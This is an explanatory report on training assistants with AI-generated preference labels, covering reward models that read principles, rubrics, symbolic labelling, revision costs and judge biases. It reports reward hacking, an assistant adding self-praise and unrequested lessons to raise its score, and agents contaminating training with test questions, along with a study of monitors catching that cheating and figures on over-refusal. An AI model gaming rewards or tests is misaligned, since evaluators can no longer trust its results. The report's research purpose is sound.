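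Direct scoring also moves costs from preparation to training. A developer can afford a large labelling model because it judges each stored pair only once, but a grader has to score every answer the model being trained writes during reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model for direct scoring to reduce computing costs, although on pairs of summaries it agreed with human labels only 63% of the time, compared with 78% for the largest.

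### Reward models that read principles

A developer can keep scoring costs down with a reward model that takes written principles as part of its input. In Constitutional AI, the labelling model is given a principle but the reward model isn't, so the reward model learns a fixed blend of all the principles. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained to take the prompt, the answer and the principles together. The developer can then change the scores by editing the principles, without updating the reward model's weights.

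The difficulty is getting the reward model to use the principles. If the same answer were better under nearly every principle in the training data, the model could learn which answers are generally good without using the text of the principles. The researchers therefore wrote a negative version of each principle. For example, the principle on conciseness favours answers that deal with the question efficiently, while its negative version favours answers that avoid the question.

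For every pair of answers, a labelling model judged which one fitted each principle better and by how much. The researchers then gave the reward model a random selection of principles, some in their negative version, and took the label from the principle on which the answers differed most. Suppose answer A scores 2.0 higher on conciseness and answer B scores 0.5 higher on honesty. If both principles are in their usual form, the label is A. If the conciseness principle is replaced by its negative version and this reverses the judgement on conciseness, the label becomes B. The answers are the same in both cases, so the reward model can predict the label only by using the principles.

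This let Sun and colleagues correct bad habits during development. In early experiments, their assistant learned three ways of raising its reward without giving better answers. It offered general advice in place of a concrete solution, praised its own answer at the end, and added unrequested lessons, such as a second worked example after solving a maths problem. In ordinary RLHF, a developer would normally fix this by collecting new preference labels on the assistant's latest answers. The researchers instead kept the same reward model and wrote one extra principle against each habit, which they report had a marked effect.

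The finished assistant, Dromedary-2, started from the largest Llama 2 model. It scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, against 6.9 for Meta's own assistant based on the same model. Meta had used more than 1.4 million human preference labels, while Dromedary-2 used none, relying on six written examples and 31 principles. The reward also included bonuses for longer answers and for answers in several languages, so the principles weren't the only influence. MT-Bench measures general quality, so the result doesn't show how closely the reward model would follow a principle that contradicted its training.

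Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, tested this ability more directly. They wrote 200 principles on content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model and the other 50 to test it. Four leading models, including GPT-4.1, supplied the correct rankings for both training and testing. Two people checked every test ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted.

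| Model | Correct order on pairs, with unfamiliar principles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| *RewardAnything*, 8 billion parameters | 81.9% |
| The model that *RewardAnything* started from | 71.3% |
| Best of three conventional reward models | 71.4% |

A fairly small reward model can therefore match a much larger general model at applying principles it hasn't seen before, though both still put almost one pair in five in the wrong order. The scores may be too high, because GPT-4.1 helped set the correct answers and *RewardAnything* learned from rankings produced in the same way.

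How a developer trains such a reward model matters as much as giving it the principles. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the reward model wrote out its reasoning and received a higher reward for rankings closer to the correct ones. When they used the same data for supervised training instead, accuracy fell to 62.3%, which was worse than with no training. They suspect that the supervised model memorised its examples. They liken that model to *SALMON*'s approach, and the comparison raises some doubt about how well *SALMON*'s older reward model would apply an unusual principle.

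The researchers then used *RewardAnything* to train an assistant on a principle much like the change Anthropic wanted in 2022. The assistant was to refuse harmful requests but not safe ones, and to respond to unsafe requests gently and with alternatives. The researchers supplied the text of this principle and 2,000 prompts, but no preference labels. For comparison, they trained a second assistant on the same prompts with a leading conventional reward model.

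The assistant trained on the written principle refused slightly fewer safe requests than either the second assistant or the original model. It still refused most unsafe ones, but more of those refusals offered sympathy and alternatives. GPT-4.1 also preferred its answers on general questions. This is good evidence that a paragraph of text can produce a specific change in an assistant. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had then revised the paragraph and trained again, since they tested only the first version.

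The wording of a principle affects how well a reward model applies it. Yu and colleagues got better results from structured rules with explicit priorities. Developers will therefore probably need to spend some time testing draft rules on example answers, as OpenAI's researchers did with the questions for their grader.

### Rubrics for individual prompts

General principles often leave out what matters in a particular answer. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points, that a grader uses to score an answer. In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly used rubric scores as rewards for tasks where no program can check the answer.

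A rubric for the earlier question about painkillers might give five points for explaining when the two drugs are safe together, three for stating the daily limits and two for mentioning conditions that make them dangerous. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 7 out of 10, or a reward of 0.7. If the developer later wants plainer language, it can add a two-point criterion for it. The same answer then gets 0.75 if it is plainly written and 0.58 if it isn't.

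If every prompt has its own rubric, a small change to the rules could affect thousands of rubrics. The developer has to find the affected rubrics, much as it would have to find outdated labels. It can reduce this work by keeping general criteria, such as plain language, in one shared list and using separate rubrics only for facts about each question. It can also have a model write the rubrics from general instructions and regenerate them when the instructions change.

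Some designs use one set of principles for every prompt. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites QA-LIGN, a 2025 system that splits the reward into separate checks for each principle. Its developers report better alignment. Other reward models from 2025 generate several principles for each prompt and choose the best. Yu and colleagues object that people can reasonably rank the same answers differently, so no single set of principles is right for everyone. A reward model that chooses its own criteria also gives less control to a developer who has a specific new rule to apply.

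When a grader adds up marks for separate criteria, high marks on some can make up for failure on others, even on a requirement that should never give way. To prevent this for safety, the developer has to give it enough weight to outweigh all the other criteria combined, and check that weight again whenever new criteria are added. OpenAI's reward for safe completions instead multiplies helpfulness by safety, so an answer that scores zero for safety gets no reward.

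### A classifier that takes its policy as input

The same approach is useful outside training. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify content according to a policy the developer supplies with each request. A conventional safety classifier learns its policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new examples and more training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer edits the policy text and runs the classifier again. The model also outputs its reasoning, which can help the developer find a badly worded rule.

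OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from a written policy, and that reasoning about every item takes more time and computing. Labels may therefore work better for a company with a stable policy and a lot of content, but a written policy helps more when the rules change often or when the company has few examples of a new kind of harm.

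A developer could use such a classifier to check stored answers after a revision or to help grade new ones. It would be a limited reward by itself because it only detects whether an answer breaks the policy. A useful answer and a bare refusal may both comply, so the developer would also need a helpfulness score to tell them apart.

### Keeping the facts separate from the rules

In most of these systems, a language model still determines whether an answer satisfies a rule. Lyu and Rahmani point out that this judgment is hard to verify, and that running the model again doesn't reveal what led to it. In October 2026 they proposed Symbolic Preference Labeling, in which the model describes the prompt and answers, and a fixed set of rules determines which answer is better. This method produces preference labels before training rather than scores during training, but those labels could be unusually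 easy to revise.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B in their experiments, first records ten attributes. Six describe the prompt, including its topic, whether the user gives an educational, historical or fictional reason for asking, and whether the request is for a method or for step-by-step instructions. Four describe the answer, such as whether it is a refusal and whether it contains real information. Eight written rules then assign one of five verdicts, listed here from best to worst:

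| Verdict | Rank |
|---|---|
| Helpful compliance | 4 |
| Justified refusal | 3 |
| Partial compliance | 2 |
| Unjustified refusal | 1 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 |

If two answers have different ranks, the higher-ranked one is labelled as preferred. In one stored pair, a user wanted examples of boring and entertaining adverts for lawyers. One answer discussed them and the other declined. The model had recorded the topic as harmless, so the rules gave the first answer a rank of 4 and the second a rank of 1. Anyone who disagrees with the label can see whether the recorded topic, the rule or the ranking caused it.

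Because the attributes are stored, a program can recompute the labels without the language model. Lyu and Rahmani did this for all 481 pairs in their dataset, and the program reproduced all 465 labels and left out the same 16 pairs. They also used a solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold at the same time, to confirm that no two rules could give the same answer conflicting verdicts.

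The published experiments recomputed the labels under the same rules and did not test a changed one, so it is only an inference from the method's design that it would also work for a revised rule. Under the published rules, the assistant should answer a general question on a sensitive topic if the user gives an acceptable reason for asking. If the user gives no reason, usually no rule applies and the pair of answers gets no label. Suppose a user asks, without giving a reason, which household chemicals are poisonous to dogs, and the stored answers are a helpful list and a refusal. If the developer decides that such questions need no stated reason, it can delete that condition from two rules. A program would then label the list as better, using attributes recorded before the revision.

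The solver could also catch a mistake in this revision before any training. Under another rule, a refusal about self-harm is justified if it gives crisis resources, even if the user gave no reason for asking. After the edit, that same refusal would count as both justified and unjustified, and the developer would have to decide which rule takes priority. With human labels or an ordinary grader, the contradiction might appear only as inconsistent choices.

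Stored attributes aren't enough to apply a revised rule that depends on something nobody recorded. Under the published rules, any informative answer to a request for dangerous instructions counts as harmful compliance, whether it gives usable instructions or a safe overview. OpenAI introduced that distinction with safe completions. To adopt that policy, a developer would have to define a new attribute and have the model assign it to every stored answer.

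Mistakes in the attributes also carry over from one version of the rules to the next. On 200 prompts that six people had labelled, the model was right about requests for a specific method 94% of the time, but only 76% of the time about requests for step-by-step instructions. In 43 cases it recorded a request for step-by-step instructions where the human labels had none. That mistake can cause a helpful answer on a sensitive topic to be labelled as harmful compliance, and recomputing the labels under a new rule would repeat it. The researchers didn't check the attributes of the answers against human labels.

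The training results are modest. The researchers also had Llama judge the pairs directly, using a written description of the same rules. The two methods disagreed on 93 of the 443 pairs that both labelled. An assistant trained on the recorded rules refused 40.5% of harmless requests designed to look dangerous, compared with 45.6% for one trained on Llama's direct judgements. Both refused about 85% of harmful requests. Lyu and Rahmani designed this comparison after they knew their main results, and they call it exploratory. They also used their own method to select the pairs, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better in general. Recorded rules would appeal to a developer with a changing objective mainly because the developer could inspect and recompute the labels, rather than because they produced a much better assistant.

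### What the developer has to redo

All of these designs let the developer change the written standard without buying a new set of human preference labels. The developer still has to retrain the assistant to change its behaviour, and have people test the result. The designs differ in the work required before retraining.

| Design | What people change after a revision | What the developer runs again before training |
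|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards (Mu and colleagues) | The rules, plus the questions and gold labels for any proposition that is new or has a new meaning | The example answers affected by the change, and the fitting of the weights |
| Direct scoring (Lee and colleagues) | The scoring instructions | Nothing, apart from a check of the new scores |
| Reward models that read principles (Sun and colleagues; Yu and colleagues) | The principles | Nothing if the reward model follows the new text; otherwise its training |
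| Rubrics for individual prompts | The shared criteria, or the instructions for writing rubrics | Every rubric that the change affects |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The policy text | The classification of any stored content that the developer wants to reuse |
| Symbolic Preference Labeling (Lyu and Rahmani) | The rules or the ranking, and the definition of any new attribute | The calculation of the labels, and the language model only for new attributes |

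## How long a revision takes once labelling is automated

A developer can rewrite a principle in an afternoon, but the revision isn't finished until someone has trained an assistant on the new wording and tested it. No controlled measurement of the whole cycle appears to exist. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same revision to two teams, one using human labels and one using AI feedback, and time both until their assistants passed the same test. The public evidence consists of prices per label, a few labelling speeds, and developers' own accounts of which steps became faster.

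### The price of a model's label

Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling with a model costs less than a tenth as much as labelling with people. Their estimate was for a task in which the labeller reads a Reddit post and two summaries. The model reads about 830 tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes 61 tokens of reasoning, once for each order of the summaries. At GPT-4's prices in September 2023, both passes together cost $0.06. Google Cloud charged about $0.11 for a person to classify 50 words, so the 304 words of an average post and its summaries would have cost $0.67.

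The experiment used labels from PaLM 2 and existing human datasets, so nobody paid either of the estimated prices. The estimate leaves out labeller training, higher pay for specialists and the work of setting up the labelling model.

Other estimates give larger ratios. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's models to simulate human labellers for $6 per 1,000 labels, which they estimated was 50 times cheaper than crowdworkers. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that their synthetic examples cost one or two cents each, including the cost of writing the conversations and answers. For helpfulness, almost 99% of that cost was for judging, because the labelling model voted 32 times on every pair. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a hate-speech label from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent.

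| Estimate | Human label | Model label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 | 11 |
| Dubois and colleagues, general instructions | about $0.30, from their ratio | $0.006 | 50 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.0102 | 127 |
| Banerjee and colleagues, summaries | $1.30 | $0.0194 | 67 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, hate speech | $0.083 | $0.001 | about 80 |

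The ratios differ by a factor of more than ten, but the difference hardly matters to a developer. Even at 6 cents each, relabelling the 25,000 pairs in the earlier illustration would cost $1,500 instead of $250,000.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether people and models can tell if "they" means one person or several, reports that people needed one to two hours per 100 examples, or roughly a minute each. A model needs seconds to minutes per example, though the researchers didn't time it, so a single automated judgement may be no quicker than a human one. The developer saves time because it can run thousands of judgements at once, at any hour, without waiting for a vendor to be available.

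### From eight weeks to two

If human labelling takes six weeks, as in the smaller contract that Lambert describes, and training and testing take one week each, a revision takes eight weeks. If a model does the labelling in a day instead, the revision takes about 2.1 weeks. Labelling is then 42 times faster, but the whole revision is only 3.7 times faster.

In general, if labelling takes *L* weeks, everything else takes *R* weeks, and labelling becomes *s* times faster, the gain for the whole cycle is

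$$G = \frac{L + R}{L/s + R}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With *L* = 6 and *R* = 2, the gain cannot exceed 4, even if labels arrive instantly. A developer that already labels in a day has a 15-day cycle and would save at most one day by labelling faster. Cutting testing from a week to two days would save five days.

The gain from automated labelling also depends on what else the revision cycle includes. The table adds two weeks to agree the new rules, and then a second round of labelling, training and testing after the developer finds a fault.

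| What the cycle includes | Human labels | Model labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, training and testing | 8 weeks | 2.1 weeks | 3.7 |
| The same, plus agreeing the rules | 10 weeks | 4.1 weeks | 2.4 |
| The same, plus a second round after a fault | 18 weeks | 6.3 weeks | 2.9 |

These figures overstate the time AI feedback saves, because they assume each stage starts only after the previous one finishes. When labels are delivered weekly, some training and testing happens during the six weeks. But the example also leaves out the time a developer spends finding a vendor and training labellers before the first label, which would make the saving larger.

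### Finding a fault and starting again

Mu and colleagues argue that automated labelling is faster mainly because mistakes are quicker to fix. When they improved one of their grader's questions, they could apply the change to all the data immediately. Improving the instructions for human labellers doesn't correct existing labels, so the developer may have to replace them. Faults also tend to appear only after reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's over-refusal did, so a team using human labels may discover in the eighth week that it needs more labels.

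The argument is convincing, but Mu and colleagues give no times for either method. Their own repair was also quicker than collecting the data again, because they could swap stock refusals into the human data by hand.

A developer can catch some faults before reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues set aside part of their synthetic answers and counted how often the combined reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one. If the error rate had been high, they would have known to change the features or the weights without waiting for a training run.

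A quick check of a reward model's accuracy can mislead developers about which assistant people will prefer. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on labels made with a short prompt and another on labels made with a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The first reward model matched human choices more often, 77.9% against 74.2%. But after reinforcement learning, human evaluators preferred summaries from the assistant trained with the second reward model 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length.

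Banerjee and colleagues suggest a quick check after training: counting the answers that stop mid-sentence. When they raised the synthetic data budget for one small model, Olmo-3-7B, to $1,000, its win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% and the share of unfinished answers rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. They recommend a full evaluation when this share rises sharply, but warn that a steady share doesn't rule out problems.

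### OpenAI's "months to hours"

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) claims that GPT-4 cut the cycle for changing a content policy, the rules on what a platform allows, "from months to hours".

An expert first writes the policy and labels a small gold set of examples. GPT-4 then uses the policy to label the same examples without seeing the expert's answers. Where the labels differ, the expert asks GPT-4 for its reasoning, looks for ambiguous wording and clarifies the policy. The expert repeats this process until satisfied.

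The hours in OpenAI's claim cover drafting a policy, labelling examples and collecting feedback. They don't cover retraining an assistant, because GPT-4 can apply a new policy as soon as it has the text. A platform with a lot of content can choose to train a smaller model on GPT-4's labels. In the eight-week example, the claim would apply to the rules and the labelling, and the two weeks of training and testing would remain.

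OpenAI's text doesn't report a timed comparison, define when the cycle starts and ends, or give the number of policies involved. The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* interprets the "months" as the time needed to train human moderators. If that is right, the time saved would be smaller for a developer whose labellers already know most of its rules.

Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* questions whether GPT-4 can accurately explain why it chose a label. An expert who trusted a wrong explanation might edit the wrong sentence in the policy, although the next run on the gold set would probably show that the disagreement remained. OpenAI's claim is believable as a description of how quickly an expert can test a draft policy, but a developer can infer little from it about how soon a revised assistant will be ready.

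### Agreeing rules, tuning prompts and paying for computing

Mu and colleagues assume that the people responsible have already agreed on an updated policy, and treat its design as outside their paper's scope. If agreement takes two weeks, it accounts for a fifth of the ten-week cycle with human labels but almost half of the 4.1-week cycle with model labels. OpenAI's moderation process may shorten this stage a little, since people can see within hours how a draft rule treats real examples, but they still have to decide how they want those examples treated.

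Someone then has to turn the agreed policy into instructions that a model applies correctly. Lee and colleagues tried eleven prompts for judging summaries and found that adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement with human labels from 77.4% to 69.8%. The short and detailed prompts used for their two assistants differed by only 1.9 points in agreement, yet evaluators could tell the resulting summaries apart. A developer therefore has good reason to spend several days on prompts, and needs new gold labels to evaluate them.

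Computing can also cost more than labelling once a model supplies the labels. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU hours in their experiments. At $1.75 an hour, the rental price cited earlier for adapting a small model, that would cost about $17,000, five times as much as their two synthetic datasets. They trained many models, so one revision of a small assistant would cost far less. But a developer who uses cheap labels to revise more often pays for training each time.

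### People as testers

Lee and colleagues needed few people to produce their labels but many to evaluate the results. Three people judged each of roughly 6,000 answers, for a total of about 18,000 ratings. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), which describes a way to extend a small number of preference labels to a larger dataset, estimates that a full human evaluation would have taken about 20,000 judgements. The researchers instead used a model as the judge and had four people check six of the comparisons between assistants, with 250 judgements for each.

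The people and the model favoured the same assistant in all six. This supports using a model to pick out clear winners, but 250 judgements are too few to confirm a difference of two or three percentage points.

More frequent revisions add to this work. If each revision took 2.1 weeks, a developer could make about 24 a year. If people made 1,500 comparisons for each one, which is roughly what two assistants would need at the rate in *Constitutional AI*, they would make 36,000 a year, more than the 25,000 pairs in the illustrative labelling round.

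Developers can reduce the load by using simulated labels to choose the training method and bringing in people at the end. Dubois and colleagues ranked eleven methods in simulation and again with human labels and human evaluators. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order, or 0.94 when they counted only models they had trained themselves.

AlpacaFarm used 13 simulated labellers and reversed a quarter of the labels at random to make its simulation realistic. With a single GPT-4 labeller and no added noise, the simulation failed to reproduce over-optimisation, in which an assistant's reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. The result is useful for choosing a training method, but because the idea of a good answer stayed fixed, it doesn't show that simulated labellers would correctly rank assistants trained on different versions of an objective.

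### Automated loops with a human pause

By 2026, AI agents could run the full cycle of proposing, testing and revising for some research tasks. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how much human direction still helps. Their agent, built on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, created tests for other AI agents and revised each test over ten rounds. After each round, it received a critique from a reviewer model and the scores of models that had attempted the test. The aim was to make the tests harder, so lower scores were better.

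A test of whether an author's reply answers a reviewer's criticism had a score of 84.4 when it was built with one sentence of human direction, and 43.5 when it was built with detailed instructions and a chosen set of source material. An agent that had no direction and chose its own subject produced a test with a score of 90.

The researchers also tried stepping in during a run. On a test about hidden bugs in training code, the score was still above 92 after five rounds. They then split the run into two branches and gave one of them three human instructions on how to build the tasks. The best accepted version from that branch scored 64.2, against 88.1 for the branch that continued without them.

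Each test had only ten tasks, and the paper is about building tests, not revising an assistant. But a developer automating its revisions must also decide when to involve people. These results favour writing a detailed specification at the start and having people review the work when progress stops, which would take less time than having them review it after every round.

### Twenty revisions and one test set

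The score alone was a poor guide to which version to keep. In the fifth round of the run with detailed instructions, the test about authors' replies reached 47.4, its lowest score so far, but the reviewing model rejected it as infeasible. The agent went back to the version from the third round and later reached 43.5 with a test that passed every check. Li, Jin and colleagues also kept some models out of the loop and used them to check that the test wasn't hard only for those in it.

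A developer who makes many cheap revisions and keeps whichever scores best will partly be selecting for luck. Suppose 20 revised assistants are all exactly as good as the current one, so each has a true win rate of 50%. On a test of 500 prompts, the typical error in a measured win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 54% on average. The best of five would score about 52.6%, and the best of 100 about 55.6%. On 500 fresh prompts, the winner would fall back to around 50%.

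In practice, the effect would be smaller because all the assistants answer the same prompts, so the errors would overlap somewhat. Reinforcement learning also adds variation, which is why Mu and colleagues averaged their results over five saved versions of each assistant. A developer on an eight-week cycle could make only six or seven revisions a year, so it would have few chances to be misled this way.

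Revising a rule after reading its failures can cause more overfitting than chance does. If a developer rewrites a rule until the assistant passes 500 particular prompts, the rule may work on those prompts and few others. A grader tuned on a gold set can overfit in the same way. Mu and colleagues split their 518 gold answers into 351 for training and 167 for testing.

Testing on new prompts doesn't help if the test uses the same criteria as the training reward. OpenAI's automatic safety test used the same propositions as the reward, and Mu and colleagues acknowledged that the two could share errors. Their blind human evaluation ranked the three assistants in the same order as the automatic test, which makes the result more trustworthy.

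Using an agent for the revisions adds the risk that it will train the model on the test data. Li, Jin and colleagues cite PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can train language models. Its organisers had to audit their leaderboard again after agents built training data around the test questions. To find out whether models can catch such cheating, Li and Jin's team assembled 169 records of research runs that contained it. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheating. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheating and false alarms.

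The experiment shows that models often fail to spot cheating. It does not show that agents cheat often, because the researchers inserted the cheating into 128 of the records themselves, and in early trials their agents rarely cheated when told not to. A developer would be unwise to rely on a model alone to protect its test data.

It is safer to keep a separate test hidden from the agent and the people editing the rules, and to use it only for versions the developer is ready to release. If four of the 24 revisions in a year reached that stage, people would make 6,000 comparisons instead of 36,000. The developer would also have to replace the test prompts occasionally, because each release decision reveals a little about the test.

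## Errors that remain when a model supplies the labels

A developer can have a model relabel 25,000 pairs for about $1,500, but a model that misjudges one kind of answer may do so in every pair that includes it. People also make many labelling mistakes. It matters a great deal for training whether the mistakes vary from one judgement to the next or all err in the same direction.

### Asking seven people, or one model seven times

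Suppose a person picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, and different people make their mistakes independently. If *n* people judge the pair, where *n* is odd, and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each person independently picks the right label with probability *p* = 0.7, a majority vote is right 83.7% of the time with five people and 87.4% with seven. Because their mistakes are random, the developer can make the majority label more accurate by paying for more judgements.

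Suppose a labelling model is right on 85% of pairs and makes the same choice every time it sees a given pair. It is slightly more accurate than the majority vote of five people, but less accurate than that of seven. Asking the model repeatedly doesn't improve its accuracy, because its errors are systematic: it gets the same 15% of pairs wrong each time.

Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 write out its reasoning 16 times for each pair of summaries, with some randomness in the wording, and averaged the resulting preferences. Agreement with human labels fell to between 72.8% and 76.2%, from 78.0% for a single run without randomness. The randomness may have caused the fall by making the reasoning worse. Comparing 4 samples with 16 is a better test of repetition, since both used randomness, and those results differed by no more than 0.4 points. Most of the model's disagreements with people therefore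 don't seem to have come from an unlucky run.

Random errors do less harm in training than systematic ones. Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but random slips reverse a fifth of the labels. A then wins 68% of the time, and the best-fitting score gap between the two answers shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still gets the higher score. A systematic error can put B ahead, and collecting more labels from the same source only adds evidence for the wrong ranking.

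### The order of the answers

Lee and colleagues measured one systematic error by showing PaLM 2 each pair of summaries in both orders and counting how often it chose the same position both times, which meant it had picked different summaries.

| Labelling model | Same position chosen in both orders | Position it favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Largest PaLM 2 | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
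| Small PaLM 2 | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| Smallest PaLM 2 | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

The direction of the bias differed even between models in the same family, so a developer who switches the labelling model between revisions could reverse the bias without noticing.

Position bias is one of the easier systematic errors to remove, because the developer controls the order of the answers. Shuffling them turns the bias into random error. Averaging the model's judgements over both orders cancels much of the bias within each pair, at twice the cost, but the resulting label carries little information when the model's preference depends mainly on order. If the model gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.10 when A comes second, the average is 0.525, which barely favours A. With the smallest PaLM 2, a developer might pay for two judgements and learn almost nothing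 from them on half the pairs. A grader that scores one answer at a time avoids this problem.

### Longer answers and a familiar style

A developer can't swap the lengths of two answers in the same way. In Lee and colleagues' study, the assistant trained on AI feedback wrote summaries averaging 164 characters and the one trained on human feedback averaged 161, compared with 132 for the supervised baseline. Longer summaries tended to win. To estimate how much length mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the human evaluators' choices from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to calculate the win rate for summaries of equal length.

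| Comparison with the baseline | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, AI feedback | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, human feedback | 73% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, AI feedback | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, human feedback | 64% | 61% |

For summaries, more than half of each assistant's lead over a 50% win rate was associated with length. The effect was the same with human labels as with the model's, so switching between them wouldn't have solved the problem. Correcting for length may remove too much of the lead, because a longer summary can be better if it covers more of the original post. For dialogue, length made little difference.

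A labelling model can also reward an answer for looking thorough. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to label answers for an assistant at the Chinese company Tencent. They found that it tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers, even when correctness should have decided the score. This tendency improved one of the assistant's test answers and made another worse. When a user asked what a $25 haircut cost with a 15% tip, the assistant gave the right total both before and after reinforcement learning, but human evaluators preferred the later answer because it showed the working. When a user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the original assistant supplied it, while the retrained one added a long commentary that misdescribed the poem.

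Models used as judges may also favour answers from systems similar to themselves, as Zheng and others found in 2023 (cited in Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*). When both answers come from the assistant being trained, a preference for one developer's models can't bias the choice between them, but a preference for a certain style still can.

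A labelling model may favour answers from models related to it, and the risk is greater when the answers come from several sources. Li, Xiao and colleagues collected nine answers to each prompt: one from the assistant they were training, four from similar models and four from others, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Their labelling model was therefore comparing answers from related and unrelated models. They didn't test whether it favoured the related ones, but a developer with a similar mix of answers could check by comparing the model's choices with people's, separately for each source. The same bias can raise an assistant's scores in its final tests if the model judging them also supplied its training labels.

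### Three judges with one weakness

Asking several different models removes such biases only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In their paper on *JABER*, a method for checking labels made by people and models, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) cite studies that found substantial correlations between the errors of language models acting as judges. They point to shared training data, model families, prompts and evaluation criteria as likely causes. Using models from different companies addresses only some of these causes, because the developer usually gives every model the same instructions.

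Suppose three judges, each right 85% of the time, all prefer answer A, and the developer had no reason to expect either answer to be better. If their errors are independent, the odds that A really is better are

$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.15}\right)^3 \approx 182$$

to 1. Now suppose that on 10% of pairs, all three fall for the same misleading feature, such as extra length, and that on the others they err independently. Each judge can still be right 85% of the time overall if it is right on 94.4% of those other pairs. But when all three agree, they are right only 88% of the time. The developer would expect about one mistake in 180 unanimous labels and get one in nine.

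Yang and colleagues describe a similar case. A labeller wrongly prefers the longer of two answers, and two further judges with the same bias approve the label. A system that treats their approvals as independent evidence becomes more confident and accepts the label. The researchers prove that, under a persistent shared bias, such a system can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. When another approval is equally likely whether the label is right or the judges share a bias, no number of approvals can distinguish the two cases.

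### Questions the labelling model cannot answer

A labelling model has particular trouble with problems it can't solve itself. Li, Xiao and colleagues built their training set from 18,500 prompts, 55% of them in Chinese. They had gpt-3.5-turbo reason in writing, compare the answers in both orders and average its scores. Human evaluators then checked 500 pairs from each main category.

| Type of prompt | Labels correct, model alone | Labels correct, with known answers |
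|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% (method unchanged) |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 56.6% | 56.6% (method unchanged) |

On multiple-choice questions, the model's labels were no better than chance (50%). Having the model write out its reasoning and swapping the order of the answers did not fix this.

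The researchers addressed these errors by giving the model the correct answer, which works only when someone already knows it. The model first checked whether each response reached that answer, and every correct response ranked above every incorrect one. It then compared the correct responses by their reasoning. Pairs in which both responses were wrong counted as ties and had no effect on the reward model. Labelling a prompt this way cost ¥0.35 instead of ¥0.32.

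To test the effect on the assistant, a team of about 20 people judged answers to 240 prompts. They compared each trained assistant with the starting model, and separately marked each answer as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and helpful.

| Assistant | Win ratio against the starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 62.9% |
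| Trained on the model's own labels | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Trained with known answers | 56.9% | 65.0% |

People preferred the assistant trained on ordinary AI feedback even though fewer of its answers were satisfactory. Li, Xiao and colleagues explain that the training had mostly improved the style of answers that were already good enough, while adding mistakes elsewhere. Judged by win ratio alone, the training would have counted as a success.

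The human results are based on small numbers. The drop in satisfactory answers was 11 prompts out of 240, and the gain with known answers was five. Standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding provide better evidence. After 360 training steps, the average score had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with ordinary AI feedback but stayed at 47.3 with known answers. The improved method also included about 1,000 extra safety prompts, so not every difference comes from checking answers. Better labels for mathematics didn't raise the assistant's own mathematics score, and seem mainly to have prevented damage.

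These results date from 2024, and current models solve far harder problems than gpt-3.5-turbo could. But labelling models still fail on harder judgements, as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B did in the experiments on *RewardAnything* and Symbolic Preference Labeling. A developer should therefore measure accuracy separately for each type of prompt, because accuracy can average 85% even when the labels for one type are no better than chance.

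### From a 60% preference to a fixed habit

Reinforcement learning can turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the assistant, and it could do this with the outdated preference for evasive refusals. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and a labelling model chooses the longer one 60% of the time. The longer answer then scores about 0.41 higher. If the assistant began by writing each kind half the time, training would shift it towards the longer kind.

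| Penalty β | Share of longer answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

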